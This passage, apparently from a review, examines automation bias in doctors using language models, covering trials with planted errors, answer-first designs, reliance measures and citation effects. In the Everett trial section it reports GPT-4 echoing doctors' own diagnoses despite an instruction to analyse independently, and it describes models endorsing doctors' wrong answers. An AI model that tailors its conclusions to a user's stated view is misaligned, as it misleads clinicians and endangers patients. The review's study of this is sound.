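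Goh and colleagues saved the doctors' chats with GPT-4, apart from three lost to technical problems. Researchers could use these chats to count how often the right diagnosis appeared in a chat but not in the doctor's answer, which would directly measure under-reliance.

### Treatment decisions and trained doctors

Goh and colleagues' second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, covered decisions about patient care, including which tests to order and how to take account of the patient's wishes. Ninety-two doctors received five cases, with new information added in stages. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average and those without it 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about the same as the doctors who used it.

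The doctors with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case. Longer answers tended to score higher, and when the researchers adjusted for length, the advantage fell to 3.7 points. GPT-4 may have helped doctors write more complete answers as well as make better decisions.

A more serious limitation for studying automation bias is that graders gave credit for good answers but took nothing off for bad ones. If a doctor copied one useful and one dangerous suggestion from GPT-4, the score would go up, so commission errors could rise along with the average score.

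The researchers partly made up for this by rating the answers for harm. They rated 12.7% of the answers from doctors with GPT-4 as having a medium or high likelihood of causing harm, compared with 14.3% from doctors without it. Ratings of severe harm were about equally common (7.7% and 7.5%). These results are reassuring about GPT-4's overall effect, but they don't show how doctors responded to its mistakes, because a few bad answers caused by wrong advice could be offset by others that good advice prevented.

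*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* found a much larger benefit. All 58 doctors who completed this trial in Pakistan had been trained in AI, including language models. Those who could use a model scored 71.4% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 42.6% for those with conventional resources, and the adjusted difference was 27.5 points. Because both groups had the training, the trial can't show how much it contributed, although the abstract presents the result as evidence that doctors need AI education. The doctors without a model also scored far lower than their counterparts in Goh's first trial, which left more room for improvement.

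Even these trained doctors scored 11.5 points lower with the model than the model did alone. This pattern is common outside medicine too. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone in 85% of the studies, but on average the combination did slightly worse than the better of the two alone, especially on decision-making tasks.

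The results in medicine are similar. HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* summarises an analysis of 52 clinical studies in which AI improved clinicians' performance, but clinicians and AI together rarely reached their full potential. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a synopsis of a JAMA article, raises the possibility that a doctor's supervision sometimes makes the result less accurate.

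One exception is *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, in which students with a model made more accurate diagnoses than either unaided students or the model alone. The students with the model must have corrected or added to its answers in at least some cases.

### Errors planted in half of the cases

To study automation bias, researchers need enough cases where the model is wrong, so Qazi and colleagues planted errors in the model's advice (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*).

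Forty-four doctors in Pakistan took part between June and August 2025. They had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with conventional references and optional advice from GPT-4o. The researchers left the advice unchanged for 22 of the doctors and inserted errors into it on three of the six cases for the other 22.

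The trial's registration, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* (Lahore University of Management Sciences), describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant mistakes that trained doctors should be able to identify. The cases came in random order so that doctors could not spot a pattern. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the model.

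| Average over all six cases | Error-free advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages understate the effect of the planted errors because they cover all six cases. If both groups did equally well on the three cases where they had the same advice, the whole gap would come from the other three. The gap in those cases would be twice as large, at about 23 points for reasoning and 29 for the top diagnosis, before adjustment. On this estimate, doctors with the flawed advice still chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the affected cases.

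The true figure could be higher or lower. A doctor who noticed an error might have stopped trusting the correct advice as well, or spent so long on one case that others suffered, and some of the gap would then come from cases without errors. About 30% of doctors did not consult the model and can't have been misled by it, so the effect on those who did was probably larger than the average.

Because all 44 doctors took the AI course, the trial can't show whether the course reduced their errors. It does show that bad advice can still mislead doctors after 20 hours of training. Similarly, in the flight simulations, teaching students about automation bias reduced their commission errors but didn't eliminate them.

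The advice in this trial also differed from an ordinary chat. Syfrah, a directory of clinical trials, lists it as GPT-4o's possible diagnoses for each of the six cases, which suggests that doctors read a prepared text. If so, the advice was more like the automatic reading printed beside an ECG than a reply to a doctor's question, and a doctor's suspicion could affect how they read it but not what it contained. The trial is therefore good evidence about fluent diagnostic advice, but not about doctors asking a model to confirm what they already suspect.

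### Harm from bad advice, or the loss of good advice?

Qazi and colleagues conclude that the errors degraded the doctors' performance by inducing automation bias. But the comparison group had correct advice, not an absence of advice. The gap between the groups therefore has two parts:

correct advice − wrong advice = (correct advice − no advice) + (no advice − wrong advice)

Each term is the doctors' average score under that condition. The first bracket is the help doctors lost because the advice was no longer correct, and the second is the harm the wrong advice did. Only the second counts towards automation bias under the test this report applies to the classic findings, and measuring it requires an unaided group.

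In earlier studies with unaided groups, the share of the gap between correct and faulty aid that was due to harm varied considerably. It was only about two-fifths for missed drugs in the Australian prescribing experiment, which compared correct and faulty alerts. McKnight's Senior Living reports a study of an older kind of AI model in which clinicians' baseline accuracy was 73.0%. Accuracy rose by 2.9 points with a standard model and fell by 11.3 points with a systematically biased one, so the fall below baseline made up about four-fifths of the gap between the two models.

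Qazi's doctors could fall anywhere in this range, or outside it. In the earlier trial of trained doctors in Pakistan, those without a model scored 42.6% for diagnostic reasoning. By the rough estimate above, Qazi's doctors scored about 62% on the cases with planted errors. If the two sets of cases were equally hard, the flawed advice was better than none, perhaps because it still contained some useful findings and tests. We therefore can't assume that the 14-point gap was mostly harm, though this comparison isn't evidence that the flawed advice helped, because the cases and the doctors may well have differed.

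A trial by Teng and colleagues avoids the problem. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes how 111 medical students who had not yet begun clinical training answered 25 multiple-choice questions about written cases. One group worked without a language model, another received reliable explanations from one, and a third received authoritative but flawed explanations.

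Students given the misleading explanations were significantly less accurate than those with no model, which meets the test for a reproduced finding. The correct explanations did not improve accuracy, so the loss of good advice can't explain the lower accuracy.

Correct explanations did not help, which is odd because students who followed everything they read should have gained from them. Perhaps the students accepted plausible statements without learning how to apply them to the question. Teng's result is weak evidence about experienced doctors, because these students had little clinical knowledge to check the explanations against and could not order a test or phone a colleague while answering an exam question.

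The students' confidence was also a poor safeguard against error. They were more confident with the model's help, and those who read misleading explanations tended to be confident whether they were right or wrong, which left them little reason to ask for a second opinion.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong advice also reduced accuracy below the baseline. The article refers to the aid only as AI, so it may not have been a language model. Qazi's team has since planted errors again, with 72 doctors and a newer model, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Because this trial tested a way of preventing errors, both groups received the flawed advice, so it can't measure the harm from bad advice.

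Doctors may copy less from a model in real consultations than they do in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which some patients used a chatbot called PreA before seeing a specialist. A classifier did little better than chance at telling the specialists' notes for these patients from the notes for other patients. The diagnoses, tests and treatments recorded did not differ significantly between the two groups either.

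This is good evidence against wholesale copying in that clinic but weaker evidence against automation bias, because the notes as a whole would look almost the same if the chatbot had misled doctors about one patient in 50.

### Problems that the advice left out

None of these trials reports a separate count of omission errors. The registered plan for Qazi's trial, *Trust or Verify?* (Lahore University of Management Sciences, 2025), lists as outcomes a diagnostic reasoning score similar to Goh's and a score for the final diagnosis.

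Suppose a patient with chest pain has a torn aorta and the model suggests a heart attack. One doctor makes a commission error by following this advice even though the patient's blood pressure differs between the two arms, which points to the aorta. Another thinks of a heart attack without help, checks the advice for other possibilities, and makes an omission error by looking no further when it mentions none. Both doctors may write the same answer and lose the same points.

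A trial could measure omission errors by giving doctors advice that is accurate but incomplete. For example, the model might correctly diagnose pneumonia in a patient who also has a dangerous drug interaction, but leave out the interaction. The researchers would compare how many doctors missed the interaction with and without the advice. Skitka used this comparison for gauges, and Lyell and colleagues used it for prescriptions.

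### Would a colleague have misled them too?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who study how doctors make diagnoses, object to treating results like Qazi's as evidence of a special weakness in how people deal with machines, because wrong information from a colleague misleads people too. They think a doctor's response to advice should depend on how accurate the adviser is compared with the doctor, and on whether the two tend to make the same mistakes.

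An invented example shows why both conditions matter. Suppose a doctor working alone would be right in 70 of 100 cases and a model would be right in 80. The table compares a model whose errors are unrelated to the doctor's with one that is wrong only when the doctor is wrong too.

| Cases out of 100 | Unrelated errors | Model wrong only where the doctor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 70 |
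| Only the model right | 24 | 10 |
| Only the doctor right | 14 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 20 |

A doctor who always accepted the model's answer would be right in 80 cases in either column, ten more than without it. If the model's errors were unrelated to the doctor's, this doctor would also abandon 14 right answers. An experiment using only those 14 cases would make the doctor look dangerously gullible, although accepting the advice was a good policy overall. Planted errors can have a similar effect. The doctors in Qazi's trial had no obvious way to know that the advice was wrong in half of their cases, and GPT-4's results in Goh's first trial would have justified considerable trust.

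The last row bears on requests for confirmation. With unrelated errors, the doctor and the model would agree on the right answer in 56 cases and on a wrong one in at most 6, so at least 90% of their agreements would be correct. With overlapping errors, they could agree on a wrong answer in as many as 20 cases, and as few as 78% of their agreements could be correct. The model's agreement is therefore weaker evidence in the second column, even though its accuracy is the same in both.

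*Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (Seugling, 2026) describes a paper in JAMA Internal Medicine which argues that the reasoning errors of clinicians and chatbots add up instead of cancelling out. Stating a suspected diagnosis in the question may increase the overlap between the clinician's errors and the chatbot's.

*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) also supports the comparison with colleagues. It describes a randomised study in which doctors on internal medicine faculties rated AI-generated advice as highly as advice from human specialists. They adopted its recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed it came from. If that is generally true, Qazi's doctors might have made as many errors if the researchers had attributed the flawed advice to a senior consultant.

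A doctor can use a model's average accuracy to decide how much to trust its advice before looking at the case, but automation bias concerns what the doctor does next. The doctors in Qazi's trial had the patient's details and an average of more than 12 minutes per case, and the researchers intended the errors to be detectable. A doctor may reasonably expect good advice and still be careless in not comparing it with the findings, particularly when this takes only a minute or two. The same is true of a consultant's advice, but the errors are not harmless just because people also defer to consultants.

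A consultant who is wrong about a drug may mislead the doctors in one department, but a widely used model that makes the same error can mislead doctors in thousands of hospitals. Two doctors who each consult that model have not obtained independent opinions.

This reply would be stronger if Qazi and colleagues had shown that the doctors failed to check the advice. A doctor could score low either because they never compared the advice with the case or because they compared them carefully and were still convinced. A record of what the doctors opened, like the one in the prescribing experiment, would help to distinguish these explanations.

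The objection therefore holds against one part of the usual interpretation, that the doctors were misled *because* the advice came from a machine. Qazi's trial can't show this, since it had no group that received the same errors from a person. The possible harm to patients doesn't depend on why the doctors were misled. A trial could separate the effect of the source from the effect of the error by giving one group of doctors wrong advice from a chatbot, a second group the same advice from a named specialist, and a third group no advice.

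### Students who changed their answers

In the invented example with unrelated errors, a doctor who could always tell which answer was right would be correct in 94 cases instead of 80. So the benefit of having both a doctor and a model depends on how well the doctor can tell good advice from bad. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, looked for this ability in 185 second-year medical students who had not yet begun clinical placements.

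The students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do. They then ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot built into a web application, and ranked the diagnoses again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26, and did not change for 94. The students whose first answers were least accurate benefited most.

Of the 91 students whose accuracy changed, 71% improved. This is close to the 72% for Goddard's general practitioners, who seemed to have little ability to tell good advice from bad. The students' result is harder to interpret because each had a separate conversation with the chatbot, so they may have received advice of very different quality about the same patient.

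Hayden and colleagues also asked the students how much the AI had influenced them. Those who improved and those who got worse both reported more influence than those whose accuracy stayed the same. The researchers take this as a sign that students could not reliably tell helpful from harmful influence, and consider it consistent with automation bias.

That conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence. A student who changed an answer because of the chatbot was right to report being influenced, whether the change was good or bad. To test whether students could tell good changes from bad ones, the researchers would need to ask students how sure they were that each change was an improvement, then compare those who had improved with those who had not.

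The study also had no group that reconsidered the case without AI. Some of the 26 students might have abandoned a good answer anyway. Some of the weakest students might have improved without the chatbot, since people who do unusually badly once tend to do better the next time. The larger benefit for weak students may therefore be partly due to chance.

Similar doubts apply to research on suggested diagnoses in general. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* describes a study in which doctors were more likely to accept correct suggestions than to reject incorrect ones. A doctor who accepted 70% of all suggestions without looking at the case would produce the same pattern, because they would accept 70% of the correct suggestions and reject only 30% of the incorrect ones. The result therefore does not by itself show a particular failure to recognise bad advice.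 A better test is whether doctors accept correct suggestions more often than incorrect ones.

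## Studies in which the doctor answers first and then sees the model's opinion

If a doctor writes "pneumonia" after a model suggests it, the doctor may have followed the advice or reached the diagnosis independently. To tell which, some researchers ask doctors to write down an answer before they see the model's opinion, then let them revise it.

This design comes closest to a doctor asking a model for confirmation, because the researchers know what the doctor believed before the model replied. Some doctors also describe working in a similar way. In interviews for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, trainee general practitioners in Germany typically said they worked out their own diagnosis first and then used a language model to check or challenge it.

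These studies only partly resemble a doctor asking a model for confirmation. Participants see the model's opinion whether or not they want it. In most of the studies, the model's input also leaves out the doctor's view, whereas a real question often reveals it. One doctor in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* asked ChatGPT, "I believe that nifedipine is contraindicated due to reflex sympathetic activation, is this correct?"

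The 50 US doctors in that study watched a video of a patient with chest pain and answered four multiple-choice questions. They could change their answers to two questions after reading a prepared GPT-4 reply, and to the other two after chatting with the model. Scores rose from 47% to 65% among doctors who saw a white male patient and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black female patient. Much of the gain came from one question, on which only 12% of the doctors had first chosen to send the patient to the emergency department.

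These doctors were willing to change their minds, but an average score doesn't show how many right answers they gave up. They also all saw the same case. GPT-4 received a written description of the ECG that identified a subtle abnormality, which the doctors had to spot themselves.

### The model as a first or second opinion

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters if the doctor or the model answers first. Seventy US doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The cases and the scoring came from Goh's first trial. The doctors used GPT-4, instructed to work alongside a clinician.

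In the first-opinion group, 27 doctors pasted each case into the model and read its analysis before writing their own. In the second-opinion group, 43 doctors first answered using ordinary resources. They then pasted in the case and their answers, read the model's analysis, and kept or revised what they had written. Doctors in both groups could also see a table that combined their diagnoses with the model's and included a critique of each one.

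Doctors averaged 85% when they used the model first, 82% when they used it after giving their own answers, and 75% with ordinary resources alone. The model alone averaged 87%. The 75% comes from the first answers of the group that used the model second, so some of that group's improvement may have come from simply reconsidering their answers. The comparison between 85% and 75% avoids this problem because it is between randomly assigned groups.

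GPT-4 brought no clear benefit on the same cases in Goh's first trial. Everett and colleagues attribute the difference to the special instructions. Prior experience may also have helped, since 8% of their doctors had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in Goh's trial.

The most useful results for this topic are the scores for the final diagnosis and next steps, which the researchers call clinically actionable decisions and mark out of four. In the second-opinion group, this score rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. Eleven of the 12 falls were by one point, while 29 of the 52 rises were by two or more.

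The score improved in 81% of the 64 cases in which it changed, compared with 71% for Hayden's students and 72% for Goddard's general practitioners. This difference does not show that these doctors were better at telling good advice from bad, because nobody planted errors in the model's advice, and a model that is usually right will produce mostly improvements even if doctors accept everything it suggests. The 12 cases in which the score fell may not all be commission errors, because some of those doctors may have misread or misapplied good advice.

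### An "independent" analysis that included the doctor's answers

The model had instructions to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers. While running the sessions, a researcher noticed signs that it wasn't doing so. Everett and colleagues then examined 58 cases, 29 from each group, to see whether the model's list of five possible diagnoses included all three that a doctor had written unaided.

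The model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the second-opinion cases but only 3% of the first-opinion cases. In the first-opinion group the model had not seen a doctor's answer, so the researchers compared its lists with the diagnoses that second-opinion doctors had given for the same patients. The 3% is therefore a rough estimate of how often the lists would have matched without the doctor's influence. For the recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

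This is content steering, and it happened despite an explicit instruction meant to prevent it. The researchers planned the analysis only after noticing the pattern, and it covered just two of the six patients. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged which diagnoses matched. A gap of about 14 cases to one is too large to put down to chance, but the percentages could be quite different for other patients. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) examines the same effect in larger simulations.

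All three of a doctor's diagnoses may be sensible, so the model may be right to repeat them, but a list of five then has room for only two new ideas. The combined table could mislead the doctor further. It labels each diagnosis as coming from the doctor, the model or both, so a diagnosis that the model took from the doctor could look like one they had reached separately.

In one group 96% of doctors, and in the other 97%, agreed that seeing the model's recommendations had increased their confidence in their lists of diagnoses. In the second-opinion group, some of the agreement behind that confidence came from the model repeating the doctors' own diagnoses. The doctors answered the survey after finishing all the cases, so it does not show whether their confidence rose in the cases they got wrong.

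In an older experiment, *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions before and after seeing fictitious AI advice. When the advice was wrong, the share of correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points, but the doctors' confidence rose by 5.7 points.

Many of the second-opinion doctors also did little to question the analysis. Fourteen of the 43 sent the model nothing beyond the case and their answers, compared with three of the 27 first-opinion doctors. Yet all 14 changed something in their answers.

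### Who should answer first

Overall scores in Everett's trial did not differ clearly between the two orders. The first-opinion group scored 3 points higher (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10. On actionable decisions, the first-opinion group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

The second-opinion doctors may have anchored on their own first answers, or the model may have added less because their answers had already influenced its own. The trial can't separate these explanations, since the doctors in that group both answered first and showed the model their answers. A third group that answered first but pasted in only the case could help separate them. A few of the second-opinion doctors did this by mistake, but far too few for a comparison.

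Seeing the model's answer first is also bound to look good when the model is usually right, because its greater influence on the doctor then helps. That influence can do harm when the model is wrong. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, examined both kinds of case with an older type of AI that reads images. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's predictions from the start, and eight recorded their own findings before seeing the AI's.

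When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its predictions from the start agreed with it in 71% of their decisions, compared with 65% for those who answered first. On the findings where experts are least likely to disagree, radiologists who saw the predictions from the start were slightly more accurate when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). With so few radiologists, the difference when the AI was wrong could easily be due to chance.

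The doctors who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 decisions after seeing the AI's advice. That was about 5% of the decisions where they and the AI disagreed. A doctor who never changes an answer can't be misled by the advice, but there is little point in showing it to them.

Doctors seem much more willing to revise their diagnoses after reading a language model's suggestions. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), doctors diagnosed difficult kidney cases, and some then saw suggestions from GPT-5. Those who saw the suggestions revised their diagnoses 47% of the time. The difficulty of the cases may explain part of this, since only about a quarter of their first answers included the right diagnosis among the top three.

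That trial also shows how answer-first studies can overstate a model's benefit. The doctors with GPT-5 improved from 25.4% to 57.5%, a gain of 32 points, but a separate group without AI scored 37.2%, so the benefit of having the model was closer to 20 points. Doctors who expected help may have put less effort into their first answers, or the two groups may have differed by chance. Everett's trial shows no sign of this problem, because its doctors' first answers scored about the same as those of the unaided doctors in Goh's trial.

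Evidence that answering first protects people from a language model's bad advice comes mainly from outside medicine. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a randomised experiment in which trainee teachers who made their own judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation were less easily misled. However, people may become committed to a first answer and reject good advice, according to the article.

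*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) compares doctors who answered before seeing the AI's suggestion with doctors who used the AI throughout. Those who answered first still occasionally gave up a right diagnosis for a wrong suggestion. They were junior specialists and the other group were residents, so differences between the groups may have little to do with when they saw the AI's suggestion.

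These studies suggest that answering first reduces commission errors but leads to some under-reliance. However, a doctor who wants a tentative diagnosis checked has already answered first, and Everett's overlap figures are another reason to leave that diagnosis out of the prompt.

### Two measures of reliance

A final score mixes two abilities, taking good advice and resisting bad advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed measuring them separately, using only cases where the person and the AI first disagree:

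relative AI reliance = wrong first answers that the person changed to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance = right first answers that the person kept despite wrong advice ÷ all cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong

Someone with perfect judgement would score 100% on both measures. Someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse. A high self-reliance score may therefore only mean that the person rarely changes an answer.

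An experiment by Schemmer and colleagues shows why both figures are necessary. They asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were fake, before and after seeing an AI's verdict. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. This means people switched in 30% of the cases where switching was right and 28% of those where it was wrong, which is little better than ignoring the quality of the advice. The researchers nevertheless interpreted the self-reliance figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

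The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes these measures as one of three main approaches and notes that research on the validity of all three is still limited.

### Doctors who checked a model's citations

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used both measures in a study of 46 doctors working in dermatology. Their system, CORA, searches medical texts before answering and lists the passages it used. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each one, the doctor saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and could then change their own answer.

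The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven doctors improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. The table divides the 736 decisions by whether the doctor, CORA, both or neither was right at the start. The figures for "both" and "neither" were calculated from the study's totals.

| Doctor's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
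| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

The doctors changed to CORA's answer in 110 of the 171 cases where they should have, a relative AI reliance of 64.3%. They kept their own right answer in 31 of the 48 cases where they should have, a relative self-reliance of 64.6%, and gave it up in the other 35%. By rough estimates, Goddard's general practitioners changed their answer in 38% of the cases where they should have and gave up a right answer in 34% of the cases where they should have kept it. The two groups seem to have resisted bad advice about equally well, but the dermatology doctors made much better use of good advice.

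Part of that success may come from doctors' doubts about their own answers rather than from their judgment of the advice. Doctors are often less sure of their answers when they are wrong, and Goddard found that they mostly changed the answers they doubted. They would therefore correct many mistakes even if they could not tell good advice from bad. A fairer test would include cases where the doctor and the model gave different wrong answers, to measure how often doctors switched to the model's.

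The record of first answers also keeps readers from blaming CORA for errors the doctors had already made. CORA was wrong in 92 decisions, and the doctors' final answers were wrong in 61 of these. The doctors had been wrong in 44 of those 61 before they saw CORA's advice, and in the other 17 they switched from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing it.

The study had no group that reconsidered the questions without advice, so some of those 17 changes might have happened anyway. As a rough check, doctors abandoned six of the 473 right answers that CORA agreed with, or about 1%, compared with 35% of those it disagreed with. Agreement discourages changes, so doctors reconsidering without advice might abandon more than 1% of their right answers, but they would be very unlikely to abandon 35%.

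These doctors lost more right answers through under-reliance than through commission errors. They failed to adopt right advice 61 times and gave up a right answer for wrong advice 17 times. They would have scored 87.5% if they had copied CORA every time. The kidney doctors were even more cautious, adopting GPT-5's right suggestion in 85 of 178 cases (48%). They changed only one of their 69 right first answers to a wrong one after a bad suggestion. That figure is not comparable with the self-reliance figure above, because the 69 apparently include cases in which GPT-5 was also right.

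### How citations changed the doctors' responses

The doctors' ratings of the citations predicted whether they would follow CORA.

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept a right answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When the doctors thought a citation supported CORA, they followed CORA's advice nearly as often when it was wrong (65%) as when it was right (77%). Their ability to tell good advice from bad therefore depended mostly on whether they judged the citations correctly.

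Using citations as a guide was reasonable, because CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supportive citation, compared with 65.8% of the others. But about half of its wrong answers also seemed to have support. Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the fact needed to answer the question, and that such a passage may be more dangerous than no citation.

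The figure of 8 in 23 (35%) is very uncertain. The study's confidence interval runs from 17% to 53%, and if three more doctors had kept their answers, the figure would have been 48%. The difference from 92% is large enough that some real association is likely, but its size could be quite different in another sample.

The bigger problem is that the doctors themselves judged which citations were supportive, and they did so after seeing CORA's answer. A doctor who already found the answer convincing may have been more willing to call its citation supportive. A more plausible wrong answer might also be more likely both to come with a relevant citation and to change a doctor's mind. Either effect could produce the pattern in the table even if the citations persuaded nobody. The study also had no group without citations, so it can't show whether citations made doctors more or less likely to follow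 CORA overall.

Only an experiment that assigns citations at random could settle this. Chanda and colleagues suggest showing right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them, or merely match the topic, and also with no passages.

The conditions also differed from ordinary use in ways that may have made the doctors more careful. The doctors had to rate every passage before they could continue, and the software highlighted the relevant sentences. A doctor on a busy ward may notice only that a reference exists. But the researchers also hid the names of the guidelines and textbooks, and a famous name might have made a weak passage more persuasive. They used only questions for which CORA had classified the evidence it found as sufficient, which were less than half of the original set, so its citations may be less useful for other questions.

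These doctors sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from evidence they had in front of them, as did Lyell's medical students who opened the drug references. Making sources easier to open would therefore not have been enough to prevent the errors.

### Whether these errors are automation bias

Chanda and colleagues argue that the doctors in their study did not show the usual pattern of automation bias, which they think would produce high relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance close to zero. They describe the doctors as selective but poorly calibrated, meaning that the doctors' trust did not match the accuracy of the advice closely enough.

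They are right that the doctors did not simply defer to the machine, since the doctors rejected correct advice 61 times. But if automation bias required complete deference, hardly any of the classic findings would qualify. Skitka's students disregarded 35% of the wrong directives, and Lyell's students prescribed the safe drug in 36% of the cases with a false alert. The dermatology doctors kept their correct answer in 35% of the cases where a wrong answer seemed to have support. The tasks were too different for the similarity of these figures to mean much, but people can evidently show automation bias and still rely on their own judgment in a substantial share of cases.

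Some of the 17 reversals were probably commission errors, but one would have to ask the doctors why they changed their minds to know how many. The definition includes following wrong advice against other available evidence, and no passage can truly have supported a wrong answer. All the doctors had rated the passages, though, so they had not skipped checking entirely. In 15 cases they thought that at least one passage supported the wrong answer, and a doctor who honestly misreads a difficult text is not obviously deferring to the model.

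### What the reliance measures leave out

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that measures of this kind miss much of what matters in care. Doctors often accept part of a recommendation, but the measures record only whether they accepted or rejected it. Diagnosis is also just one step in caring for a patient, and even wrong advice may lead a doctor to order a useful test or see the patient again sooner.

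For example, suppose a model suggests that the invented patient with suspected polymyalgia has muscle damage from her medicines. The doctor keeps polymyalgia as the working diagnosis but orders a creatine kinase test to be safe. This would be scored under relative AI reliance as a failure to adopt a correct answer. In practice, the test would reveal the mistake, perhaps before she had taken any steroids.

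The objection applies most strongly to multiple-choice studies such as the one with CORA, and less to Everett's trial, where doctors wrote answers in their own words and earned marks for their next steps. Sivaraman and colleagues also criticise answer-first experiments because many clinical tools are used differently in practice, for example to give alerts at the bedside. That criticism matters less for chatbots, since some doctors consult them after forming an opinion.

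Sivaraman and colleagues do not want to abandon the measures entirely, either. They recommend testing AI within more of the clinician's real work. An answer-first study could do this by recording the tests and follow-up visits a doctor arranges as well as the diagnosis. Researchers would then distinguish between a doctor who gave up a correct diagnosis but ordered the test that would show it was right and one who gave it up and sent the patient home.

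### Mistakes that the model endorses

For confirmation-seeking queries, the more serious gap is that both measures exclude every case in which the doctor and the model agree. Schemmer and colleagues left these cases out deliberately because, when the first answer, the advice and the final answer are all the same, nobody can observe whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement. This rule is sensible for measuring reliance, but it excludes every case in which the model confirms a doctor's wrong answer.

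In the 44 decisions where the doctor and CORA were both wrong, no doctor ended with the right answer. Some of these doctors may have chosen a different wrong option from CORA's, so these may not all have been endorsements. In 23 of the 44 decisions, the doctor judged that a citation supported CORA's wrong answer.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy*, an earlier study of image-reading AI, dermatologists classified images of possible melanomas with and without the AI's verdict. They agreed with the AI on a wrong answer in about 8% of cases, and they kept that answer 99% of the time. When the AI correctly disagreed with them, they changed their answer 46% of the time.

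Doctors would probably have left most of those mistakes uncorrected even without the AI's agreement. None of these studies measured how often doctors correct such mistakes on a second look without advice. The rate is probably low for a written case, because the doctor sees the same facts twice and has no new reason to change the answer.

Doctors have more chances to notice a mistake with a real patient than in an experiment, because a test result may come back, the treatment may fail, or a colleague may ask a question. A model's endorsement could therefore do more harm in practice if it leads the doctor not to order the test or mention the case to the colleague. An answer-first study could test this by offering doctors an optional test after the model's reply and comparing how many order it with and without the model's endorsement of a wrong answer.

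## Tests of the models: what happens when the doctor's suspicion is in the question

A model's endorsement of a diagnosis is useful only if the model would usually not endorse a wrong one. Researchers can test this without recruiting doctors by writing the doctor's side of the exchange themselves, mistakes included, and running the model on it thousands of times. These simulations test whether the model follows errors planted in the doctor's question, whereas Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors would follow errors planted in a model's advice.

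### How to measure content steering

A model can list the same diagnoses as a doctor without copying them. Almost any list for an older woman with stiff, aching shoulders would include polymyalgia, whatever her doctor thought. To measure content steering, researchers run the model on the case alone, run it again with the doctor's reasoning added, and compare the results:

content steering = share of the doctor's items in the model's answer after seeing them − share in its answer to the case alone

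If a doctor lists five diagnoses, and the model names two of them without seeing the list but four after reading it, the steering is 80% − 40% = 40 percentage points.

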